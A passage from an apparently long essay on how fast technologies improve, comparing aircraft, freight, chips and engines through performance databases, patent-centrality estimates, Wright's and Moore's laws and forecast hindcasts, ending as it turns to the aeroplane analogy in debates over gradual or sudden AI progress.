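Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. But no series of gradually improving fission explosives existed before 1945. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy for a given mass than any chemical reaction. Brunel made the *Great Eastern* much larger than earlier ships by choice, which didn't require hidden gradual progress either.

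Grace leaves open how common the mechanism is and whether it is the right way to think about the aeroplane and the missile. The arithmetic supports her explanation in both cases, but both involve crossing the same ocean, which is an unusually effective barrier to fast vehicles with short ranges.

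## Transport compared with other technologies: performance databases and patents

Aeroplanes overtook ocean liners because they were improving much faster, but liners improved very slowly, so we can learn little from this comparison about how aeroplanes compare with machines in general. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) studied the improvement of 28 technologies, which lets us compare vehicles with computers, batteries and many other technologies.

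### How the database measures improvement

The unit of comparison is a technological domain, meaning all the devices that do the same job using the same body of scientific knowledge. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors all store energy, but by different physical principles, so Basnet and Magee (2017) treat them as three domains in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. The paper lists 71 performance measures across 27 domains in the group's data.

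Most of the measures divide what a device delivers by something that limits its user, usually cost, weight or volume. Otherwise, bolting two engines together would count as doubling performance. Power per kilogram rises only if the engine itself gets better.

The researchers find k by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of performance. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying figures in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, adding magnetic materials and hybrid maize to the original 28 domains. They fitted the lines only to record-breaking values, and only to those after 1976 where a series was long enough. Many of the series have few observations. The 30 domains have 398 in total, about 13 each, and fuel cells have five.

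| Domain | Measure | Years covered | k (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1 | 22 |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7 | 12 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Aircraft | Passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Fuel cells | Power per dollar | 1970–1996 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
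| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33.0 | 2.1 |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 43.2 | 1.6 |

Aircraft are near the middle of the full list, with eleven domains improving more slowly and eighteen improving faster. Engines and motors are among the slowest. At these rates, a tenfold gain takes 74 years for electric motors, 40 for combustion engines, 19 for aircraft and just over six for processors.

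The figure for aircraft is less comparable with the others because its measure isn't divided by cost, weight or anything else. The measure is speed multiplied by seats, essentially the one Rosenberg and colleagues used, so a larger aeroplane counts as a better one. Between the Boeing 247 of 1933 and the first 747s of 1970, it rose from 1,800 to about 205,000 seat-miles an hour, which gives a k of 12.8 per cent, close to the published rate. On a logarithmic scale, only about a quarter of that growth came from speed, and the rest came from having 366 seats instead of ten. Speed alone grew by about 3 per cent a year, no faster than the power-to-weight ratio of electric motors.

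Aviation fits poorly with Singh and colleagues' claim that k is roughly the same for different measures within a domain. Between 1933 and 1970, airliner costs per seat-mile fell by about 6 per cent a year, half the rate at which speed multiplied by seats grew.

### The cost of moving freight

Benson, Sumanth and Colling (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport*, used a measure closer to what customers pay for. They multiplied a cargo's weight by the distance it travelled and divided the result by the inflation-adjusted cost.

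| Freight | Years covered | Improvement (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1954–2004 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Sea | 1954–2004 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Rail | 1890–2001 | 1.9 | 36 |
| Road | 1947–2001 | 0.6 | 116 |
| Inland waterways | 2008–2018 | 0.4 | 173 |

The figure for sea freight is uncertain, because the summary of the same study gives 2.6 per cent. Over fifty years, the two rates produce gains of 2.9-fold and 3.7-fold. The inland waterway figure covers only ten years, in which a change in fuel prices could easily hide any technical progress.

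Road freight improved far more slowly than combustion engines did. The gap is understandable because the cost of a delivery also includes wages, fuel, taxes and the effects of regulation, and a lighter engine does not reduce the driver's pay. The improvement rate for freight is therefore a better guide to what shippers gained than the rate for engines, which better reflects what engineers achieved.

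Benson and colleagues expect automation to speed things up. They take a rate of 4.9 per cent a year for driverless road transport from other researchers' cost estimates. This is 4.3 percentage points above the historical rate for trucking, and they add the same 4.3 points to every other kind of freight. They have no measurements to support that step, but it allows a rough calculation of when driverless vehicles would become cheaper. If an established technology performs at Q_old and a newcomer at Q_new, the newcomer catches up after

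T = ln(Q_old/Q_new)/(k_new − k_old)

Benson and colleagues estimated that driverless trucks cost twice as much to run as ordinary ones in 2017. If driverless trucks improved 4.3 percentage points a year faster, they would catch up after 16 years, in 2033, but if they improved only two points faster, they would need 35 years. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* proposes that sales of a new technology begin to take off at about the time it catches up with the old one, although the paper tests this on only two cases, the shift from post to internet delivery of recorded music and of video.

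### Estimating rates from patents

Few technologies have long performance records, but most have patents. Singh and colleagues used patent citations, which link each patent to earlier ones, to estimate how fast technologies improve across nearly the whole US patent system.

They began by sorting 5.1 million patents, granted between 1976 and mid-2015, into domains. Examiners had filed each patent under both an American and an international classification. The researchers paired every American class with every international one and found the patents that belonged to both. The American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for piston engines, for example, had 20,575 patents in common. The researchers discarded any pair whose classes shared fewer patents than chance would produce. Image projectors and electrical switchboards shared two, when chance would produce about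 nine. After assigning each patent to a single pair and dropping pairs with fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 domains, which contained 97 per cent of the patents.

Next they measured each patent's centrality three years after its grant. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Raw centrality also depends on a patent's age and on how freely inventors in its field cite one another. To remove these effects, they compared the real network with a thousand shuffled versions that preserved how many citations each patent made and received. They then ranked each patent against others from the same year, which gave it a score between 0 and 1.

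The final step converts a domain's average score, X, into an improvement rate:

k = exp(6.217·X − 4.974)·exp(σ²/2)

The two numbers in the first factor come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the 30 measured rates. The second factor corrects for converting logarithms back to ordinary rates, and σ is the typical error of the fit. A domain that scores 0.1 higher than another has a k nearly 1.9 times as large. Electric motors score 0.38 and processors 0.64, so the formula predicts that processors improve five times as fast as motors, whereas the measured rates differ by a factor of twelve.

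In earlier work on the same 30 domains, centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, so it accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. The next table compares measured rates with Triulzi and Magee's estimates, which use a closely related score based on the patents each domain cites.

| Domain | Measured k (%) | Estimated k (%) | Estimate ÷ measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
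| Electric motors | 3.1 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| Batteries | 7.0 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| Aircraft | 12.2 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Electronic computation | 33.0 | 102.0 | 3.1 |
| Processors | 36.3 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Memory chips | 43.2 | 45.4 | 1.1 |

Across all 30 domains, the median error is a factor of about 1.5, and 21 estimates are within a factor of two. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a fast-improving technology such as software from a slow one such as candles, but they are much less useful for comparing vehicles with each other. Of the four transport-related domains, aircraft have the highest measured rate of improvement but the lowest estimated rate. The formula also overestimates the rates of all eight of the slowest domains. Errors may well be larger for other technologies, because the researchers fitted the formula to these 30, although they chose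 the centrality score by repeatedly fitting half of the domains and predicting the other half.

Error in the aircraft estimate may not fully explain why the two rates differ. The performance series ends in 1975 and the patents start in 1976, so the rates describe different periods.

Singh and colleagues' estimates of annual improvement for the 1,757 domains range from 1.9 per cent, for mechanical hair removal and similar skin treatments, to 228.8 per cent, for managing computer networks. The average is 19 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of domains improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year. Only 201 improve faster than computer chips, which the researchers put at 36.5 per cent, and a large share of those are in software and telecommunications.

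The highest figures should be treated with caution. A k of 228.8 per cent would mean improvement of nearly tenfold every year and nearly nine-billion-fold in a decade. Nobody has measured such a pace in network management, and the fastest measured domain, optical telecommunications, had a k of 65 per cent, so this figure is an extrapolation far beyond the formula's data. The formula already gives a threefold overestimate for electronic computation, which has the highest estimate among the 30 domains.

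Six of the twenty slowest domains concern vehicles, including towing hitches, bicycle stands and car washes, all at about 3 per cent. Combustion engines have an estimated rate of 14 per cent, and electric motors 8.8 per cent. Software for controlling combustion engines, at 176 per cent, is the only vehicle technology among the fastest twenty.

### Why some machines improve faster

A change to one part of a machine often forces changes in others. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, make this a central part of their explanation. They build on a model in which each design change affects d parts, including the part itself, and engineers keep the change only if it makes the whole machine better. If C is the cost as a fraction of its starting value, m is the number of attempts and B is a constant, then

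dC/dm = −B·C^(d+1)

The solution is C^(−d) = 1 + d·B·m. Halving the cost multiplies the left-hand side by 2^d. After many attempts, halving the cost again therefore requires about twice as many total attempts if d is 1, but eight times as many if d is 3.

Basnet and Magee assume that inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, so the number of usable ideas grows exponentially at some rate K. The improvement rate of a domain is then

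k = (A/d)·K

where A describes how strongly performance responds to a change in a design dimension, such as size.

Vehicles have many interactions of this kind. A heavier aircraft engine needs a stronger wing, which adds weight and so requires more lift. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison between computer chips and machines that carry large amounts of power. Chip designers can keep one component from disturbing the next because the signals between them need very little power. Designers of power machinery have to match each part to its neighbours to avoid wasting energy, and also deal with side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and space make them give several jobs to one part, as when an aircraft's wing also serves as its fuel tank.

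To test this, Basnet and Magee read 60 patents and noted the words inventors used when one part caused trouble for another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". They narrowed the list from 30 words to six and counted these in the patents of 27 domains. Domains whose patents used these words less tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so interactions measured in this way account for about 31 per cent of the variation in improvement rates. The result supports the theory, but word counts are a crude measure, and patent lawyers in different industries may write differently.

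Chips also benefit from scaling, because halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area. Ships benefit from getting larger, since doubling every dimension gives eight times the volume with only four times the hull area. Scaling up is harder for aeroplanes because their weight grows faster than their wing area. Yet sea freight improved less than half as fast as air freight, which suggests that scaling was not the main influence.

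The third idea is borrowing from other fields. The Wright brothers compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider must constantly balance, and learned from birds that wingtips could control roll. In Basnet and Magee's formula, however, K is the same for every domain, so borrowing explains why improvement is exponential but not why chips improve faster than engines. Singh and colleagues give borrowing a larger role, suggesting that domains with central patents improve quickly because they gain more from advances elsewhere. This is consistent with the contrast between engines and engine-control software, and with telecommunications, where Benson and colleagues report improvement rates of 14 per cent for wired transmission and 50 per cent for wireless systems built on digital chips.

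A field's research effort seems to matter little in these comparisons. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found no statistically significant link between a domain's number of patents and its improvement rate, and in the larger survey the number of patents explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. But comparing fields cannot show what would happen if one field cut its research. The OECD describes evidence that constant proportional gains, such as the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, have tended to require ever more research. If so, k could fall in any industry that stops expanding its research, even if big industries improve no faster than small ones.

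Benson and Magee also found that domains with newer patents improved faster, with a correlation of 0.54. This agrees with Lienhard's finding that technologies that began later improved faster. Their result has the same weakness as his, because many of the newest domains are digital.

### Does improvement level off?

Singh and colleagues think the S-curve that many engineers and managers expect performance to follow is only part of a longer exponential. In their view, when one design reaches its limit, another replaces it, and the domain as a whole keeps improving exponentially. They cite Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who found that the flattening he saw in components was specific to individual firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent limit in the optical equipment for making chips did not last.

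Sales do follow an S-curve, which may cause some of the confusion. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products in the United States. The car took about 17 years from 1898 to reach 10 per cent of households, six more to reach 30 per cent and another five to reach half. Across the 18 products, performance kept improving at its usual pace in the later stages, when sales growth slows, so a saturated market is poor evidence that a product has stopped improving.

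The main statistical evidence against S-curves is that a straight line fitted to the logarithms had an r² above 0.7 in all 28 of Magee and colleagues' domains, meaning that it accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation. Time also predicted performance better than effort did, since nine domains had an r² below 0.5 when the researchers used the number of patents instead. But almost any series that rises for long enough will have an r² above 0.7. The official air-speed record rose in nearly a straight line until 1955, then jumped, and has not been broken since 1976. An exponential fitted to its values at roughly ten-year intervals has an r² of 0.94. Adding a point for 2026 at the 1976 speed lowers the r² to 0.75, which is still above 0.7. Triulzi and Magee also fit their lines only to new records, so a plateau at the end of a series would add no points.

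The aircraft series shows how much this matters. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, flies at about the speed of a 747 and has around 525 seats in a typical layout. It provides 43 per cent more seat-miles an hour than the first 747s, a gain of about 1 per cent a year since 1970. At 12.2 per cent a year, the gain by 2007 would have been about ninetyfold, and a plane flying at the same speed would have needed about 33,000 seats. The slowdown affected every manufacturer and the whole aircraft, so no single firm or component explains it.

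AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven performance series with 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of them decades long. The researchers identified these periods and plateaus by eye and chose the series as examples, so their figures don't show how common plateaus are. But progress resumed after many of the plateaus, which doesn't fit either a single S-curve or a constant exponential.

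Even processors are improving more slowly on one important measure. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University show that performance on a standard set of tests grew by about 52 per cent a year until around 2003, then by 23 per cent, by 12 per cent from 2011, and most recently by 3 to 4 per cent. The database's series for processors and computation end in 2006 and 2007, before most of this slowdown.

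Singh and colleagues could reply that these are the wrong measures. Chip makers turned to running many calculations in parallel, which a test of one task at a time largely misses, and airlines wanted cheaper seats more than larger aircraft. That is fair about what customers valued, but it weakens the claim that all measures within a domain improve at about the same rate. Like Lienhard's rule for ending a series when a technology is "complete", it would also let an analyst avoid ever finding a plateau, by switching to a measure that is still rising. Magee and colleagues are more cautious, describing the exponential as imperfect even where it fits best and as a foundation for more complex models. For aircraft, a rate measured up to 1975 is good evidence of how fast airliners grew and sped up in their first half-century, but it doesn't reliably predict what they did next.

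## How well forecasts made from past rates have done

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. Mishina explains in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright plotted cost against each aeroplane's number in the production sequence. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graphs looked like straight lines. The evidence was thin, with fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, but later researchers found similar lines for ships, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the idea had already been prominent in military procurement for at least a decade.

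The rule now known as Wright's law is

y = B·x^(−w)

where x is the number of units built so far, y is the cost of the latest one, B is the cost of the first, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is 0.32. The table shows this for an invented aeroplane that takes 100,000 hours of labour the first time.

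| Aeroplane number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 100,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 | 51,200 | 22,700 | 10,800 |

The second aeroplane takes 20,000 fewer hours to build than the first. After the 100th, the factory has to build 900 more aeroplanes to cut the time for each one by about 12,000 hours. Halving the hours per aeroplane always means building 8.6 times as many in total.

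Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes interrupted them less often, the time spent setting up machines was spread over more aeroplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith gave much the same reasons in 1776 for the efficiency of a large pin factory. Smith was writing about how much a factory makes at once, while Wright's law is based on the total it has ever made. The two usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which one lowers the cost.

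### Why Wright's law often looks like a yearly rate

Wright's law contains no dates. To get one, a forecaster has to add an assumption about production. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A·exp(gt), then the cost falls at a constant yearly rate m, where

m = w·g

When w is 0.32, a product whose cumulative output doubles every five years gets 20 per cent cheaper every five years, or 4.4 per cent a year. If output doubles every two years, the cost falls by 10.6 per cent a year. Economists call this constant yearly fall a generalised Moore's law. As long as production grows exponentially, it cannot be distinguished from Wright's law using cost data.

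The two rules give different forecasts once that growth stops. Suppose a factory has built 100 aeroplanes and keeps building 100 a year. Its total doubles in one year, but the next three doublings take two, four and eight years. Under Wright's law, its costs therefore fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law they keep falling at the same rate.

### Testing six rules on 62 technologies

A hindcast tests a forecasting rule by using only the data available at some point in the past to predict later data that are already known. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules this way on 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each rule to the costs known by a given year, forecast the cost in every later year of the series, and then repeated the process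 from other starting years.

| Rule | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production, one year behind | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
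| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The rules differed little in accuracy. For a typical technology, a forecast from any of the first five was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The errors varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so knowing how erratic a technology is helps a forecaster far more than choosing the best rule. Adding variables can make forecasts worse, as it did with the Nordhaus rule, because the extra flexibility let the rule fit chance variations in the old data.

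Wright's and Moore's rules were about equally accurate because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. For each technology, Nagy and colleagues compared the measured w with m/g, the value expected if the two rules are equivalent, and found a close match.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products and technologies. They also worked out that Wright's law should do better when production has sometimes surged and sometimes stalled, because a forecaster can then estimate w more precisely. This advantage is rare because cumulative production usually grows so smoothly. Their test favoured Wright's law in one respect, since it used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For an ordinary forecast of costs ten years ahead, the yearly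 rate is therefore more convenient and about as accurate. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if somebody deliberately built more.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond used their model of a steady drift plus random yearly shocks to work out in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes. If τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, in units of the estimated yearly shock squared, is

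Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the length of its data, error in the drift matters more than future shocks. The first factor is there because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks.

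| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The errors in the table are multiples of a typical yearly shock. If costs usually stray by 5 per cent a year, an error of 14.1 shocks means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, each from six years of cost data. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this made the sizes match too, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the strength of the carry-over to fit the errors. Using more years of data also reduced the errors about as much as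 the formula implies, which suggests that the rates were fairly stable.

The selection of technologies makes the results look better than a real forecaster's would. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history. One was nuclear electricity in the United States, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting its cost in the early years would not have known to leave it out. Asking specialists might not have helped, since expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The sample also provides little evidence about transport, since it contains one series on American cars and none on aircraft.

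### From a cost forecast to a range of dates

The same model can give a range of dates for reaching a threshold. Farmer and Lafond provide all the figures needed to do this for solar panels. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The logarithm of the price had been falling by 0.10 a year, and the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15, both estimated from 33 yearly changes.

Suppose the threshold is half the 2013 price, or $0.41. The central estimate of the time to reach it is ln 2 divided by 0.10, or just under seven years. Including the shocks, their carry-over and the uncertainty about the drift gives the following chances that the price is at or below the threshold.

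| Chance | 2.5% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | 2030 | 2074 |

The range of dates is very lopsided. The price cannot halve before the forecast begins, but it may take decades to halve if the true drift is much weaker than the estimate. A forecast that gives only the central date of 2020 does not show this.

The width of the range depends mostly on the size of the shocks relative to the drift. For solar panels, the shocks were one and a half times as large as the drift. For American cars, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.08 a year, with shocks of 0.05. The same calculation for cars gives even odds that the cost will have halved after about nine years, with a range of roughly six to twelve and a half years between the 16 and 84 per cent points. The solar range is more than twice as wide, even though solar panels were improving faster.

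### Wartime factories

A hindcast cannot show whether building more of something makes it cheaper, because lower prices also bring in more buyers, and costs may fall over time regardless of how much is built. This matters to governments that subsidise a new technology in the hope of lowering its price.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to separate these causes. The government mostly ordered what its forces needed, with price a secondary concern, so low prices were not driving demand. Output also rose steeply and then fell, which makes it possible to distinguish the effect of experience from that of time. Their first dataset has 152 monthly series of labour hours, 124 of them for aircraft. The others cover the unit costs of 523 military products and the prices in contracts with branches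 of the War Department.

| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall that time explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

These percentages come from comparing changes in cost with changes in experience. Comparing the levels instead gives a 20 per cent fall in labour for each doubling of experience, the same as Wright found. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. Extra orders therefore seem to reduce costs, but by less than a simple Wright's law forecast would suggest. Products differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the estimate for contract prices is too imprecise to be statistically significant once time is included.

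The Boeing B-17 bomber shows how a forecast based on experience can fail even for aeroplanes. Mishina reports that the Seattle factory needed 142,837 hours of labour per airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. On the fitted curve, hours fall by 27.9 per cent with each doubling of the total number built. Boeing then cut output as it converted the plant to a newer bomber, and by December the hours per airframe had risen by 39 per cent to 21,357. Under Wright's law they should have kept falling, because the total number built was still growing. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that the B-17 was not typical. For a Ford armoured car, for example, the hours per vehicle kept falling after monthly output collapsed.

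The labour needed to build a B-17 fell by almost nine tenths, but the price Boeing charged fell by only 40 per cent, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up much of the cost. Even an exact forecast of labour would therefore have been a poor guide to when the bomber would reach a given price.

### Newer tests and expert forecasts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws with those of specialists. It checks forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, against the costs observed in 2019. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, reports that the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and that the models' central forecasts were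 closer for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges also included the actual cost more often. For 2030, the specialists tended to give narrower ranges than the models did.

Nearly all the forecasts in that comparison, from models and experts alike, underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts more than 11 years ahead slightly overestimated it. The two results are compatible, because six energy technologies over one decade can easily differ from 53 products over several. But together they mean that forecasters can't apply a simple correction, such as always expecting faster progress than the trend.

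Learning rates can also change. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) finds that costs began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production in five of eight energy-related products, including fluorescent lamps and installed solar panels. It links the change partly to government programmes that encouraged people to buy the products. Forecasts from the earlier data would have overestimated later costs in all five cases.

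Some tests cover performance instead of cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the actual figures for 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast range. This is a fairly easy test, since the forecast covers only four years and is based on 44 years of data. The review also describes a study of aircraft data from the yearbook *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* and Wikipedia, in which equations that ecologists use for interacting species predicted better than Moore's law or an S-curve.

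### A hindcast of the air-speed record

The official air-speed record allows a rough hindcast for a vehicle. Each forecast in the table below extends the growth between the previous two dates to the next one, either as a constant percentage or as a constant number of miles an hour. The first forecast, for example, uses only the speeds of 1903 and 1913. This resembles Farmer and Lafond's method, which also estimates the drift from the first and last values in a window.

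| Date | Actual record (mph) | Exponential forecast (mph) | Straight-line forecast (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1923 | 267 | 490 | 220 |
| October 1934 | 441 | 600 | 420 |
| November 1945 | 606 | 730 | 620 |
| August 1955 | 822 | 800 | 750 |
| May 1965 | 2,070 | 1,110 | 1,040 |
| July 1976 | 2,193 | 6,040 | 3,520 |

On average, the exponential forecasts are wrong by a factor of 1.6 and the straight-line ones by a factor of 1.3. The exponential error is close to the typical ten-year error that Nagy and colleagues found for costs. Although the record rose more than sixtyfold, forecasting no change every time would also have been wrong by a factor of 1.6, so extending the percentage growth was no better.

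Six forecasts of one record are too few to show that exponential forecasts work badly for vehicles in general. The straight line did well largely because the record happened to rise steadily until 1955. Both methods then missed the rapid gains of the next decade by about half, and forecasts based on data that included those gains were far too high for 1976. The worst errors came just after changes of pace, which neither formula predicted.

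### Forecasts for airliners

Lamb (2009), in *Exploring Commercial Airplane Introduction with Multiple Regression*, tried to predict when new long-range airliners would enter service. The study, written for a university course in technology forecasting, treats an airliner's specifications as a sign of its date. Lamb considered several, including speed, weight and fuel capacity, but kept only two because the others overlapped too much. The final formula is

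Y = 1944.98 + 2.92·R + 0.922·C

where Y is the year of entry into service, R is the range with a full load in thousands of kilometres, and C is the percentage of the structure made of composite materials, such as carbon fibre set in plastic. An extra 1,000 kilometres of range makes an airliner about three years more modern, and so does an extra three percentage points of composites.

Lamb first fitted a version of the formula to 16 models introduced between 1965 and 1996, then used it to estimate when eight later ones would be introduced. The average error was 4.6 years. The largest error was for the Boeing 777-300, which was introduced in 1998 but which the formula dated to 1985. Boeing had sold it on its size, so its range was unremarkable. Lamb took the result as support for using the formula on future aircraft, but the test was weak. All eight aircraft appeared between 1997 and 2007,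 so an average error of 4.6 years is large. Guessing 2002 for all of them would have given an average error of only 3.1 years, though nobody could have known in 1996 to guess that year.

Lamb then refitted the formula to all 24 aircraft and applied it to three still in development. Those three have since entered service, which provides a proper test of the formula.

| Airliner | Formula | Manufacturer's plan in 2009 | Entered service |
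|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-8 | 1999 | 2011 | 2011 (freight), 2012 (passengers) |
| Boeing 787 | 2035 | 2010 | 2011 |
| Airbus A350-900 | 2026 | 2013 | 2015 |

The formula's forecasts were wrong by an average of 16 years and the manufacturers' by one or two, if the 747-8 is dated from when it first carried passengers. The manufacturers had an advantage because they were already building the aircraft and knew their own schedules, but their dates were too early in all three cases.

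The formula failed mainly because of composites. No aircraft in its data was more than 25 per cent composite, and the 787 was about 50 per cent. Boeing had moved to a largely composite structure in one step, so a single design decision counted as several decades of progress. The formula erred in the opposite direction on the 747-8, a new version of an old design, because its modest specifications made it look like an aircraft of the 1990s.

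Lamb also forecast range and composites separately, using straight lines and Pearl curves. A Pearl curve is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a limit the forecaster chooses:

y = L/(1 + 10^(−A − Bt))

Here L is the limit, t is the year, and A and B come from the data. For range, Lamb set L at 19,333 kilometres, roughly halfway around the world, because an airliner with that range can reach anywhere and extra range would add little. For composites, the limit was 90 per cent of the structure.

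| Average error | Straight line | Pearl curve |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the eight later aircraft (km) | 1,220 | 1,390 |
| Range of the three planned aircraft (km) | 1,180 | 430 |
| Composites in the eight later aircraft (percentage points) | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Composites in the three planned aircraft (percentage points) | 20.0 | 14.2 |

The Pearl curve did worse than the other shape on the first set of aircraft and better on the second, for both measures. There are too few aircraft for this to be a good reason to prefer either shape. The straight line for composites reaches 17 per cent in 2010 and 50 per cent only in the 2080s, some seventy years after the 787 carried its first passengers.

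The range forecasts look better, but because range improves slowly, small errors in range become large errors in when a given distance will be reached. The straight line gains 141 kilometres a year, so a miss of 1,180 kilometres is equivalent to more than eight years.

The fuel-use curves of Peeters and colleagues were also too optimistic. Forecasters therefore overestimated progress in airliners at around the same time as they underestimated it in energy technologies.

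### What a rate can date

A past rate gives a useful date when people have recorded the relevant measure for many years and the wait is short compared with that record. The cost of the next thousand aeroplanes of an established type meets both conditions, as long as the factory keeps producing at a similar pace. The first nonstop Atlantic flight did not meet the second condition. In November 1909 a forecaster had six years of distance records and needed to look almost ten years ahead, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula an error in the estimated rate would have mattered more than future shocks.

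Past rates of improvement are much less helpful for forecasting a milestone that depends on a decision. Engineers could have built a supersonic airliner well before Concorde first carried passengers or long after it last did, and a curve of aircraft speeds doesn't account for the fuel prices and noise rules that affect whether anyone builds one. In such cases, a trend can give at most a rough idea of when the machine becomes possible.

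Before a technology's first demonstration, there is no rate to extrapolate. The distance anyone had flown in a powered aeroplane was zero until December 1903, so forecasters could not calculate a doubling time. They could not apply Wright's law either, because it requires the cost of the first unit. They had to rely on related series, which could mislead. Langley's unmanned models flew more than half a mile in 1896, but forecasters could not infer from this when a machine would carry a pilot. The power-to-weight ratio of engines was a better guide, but at best they could use it to predict the decade.

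When a technology is too new to have its own learning rate, forecasters can sometimes use rates from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much the parts had to be altered for each customer, then assigned the technology the range of learning rates seen in similar ones. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is encouraging, although a wide enough range would overlap with almost any actual cost. The method also needs a starting cost, so it can help estimate when a technology will reach thresholds after its first demonstration, but not when that demonstration will happen.

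## The aeroplane in the debate about sudden or gradual AI progress

Nobody has demonstrated an AI system that can replace the best human researchers, so forecasters have no past record to extend. Many argue from other technologies instead, often the aeroplane. In September 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued online for several days about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Each thought the Wright brothers' example supported his side.

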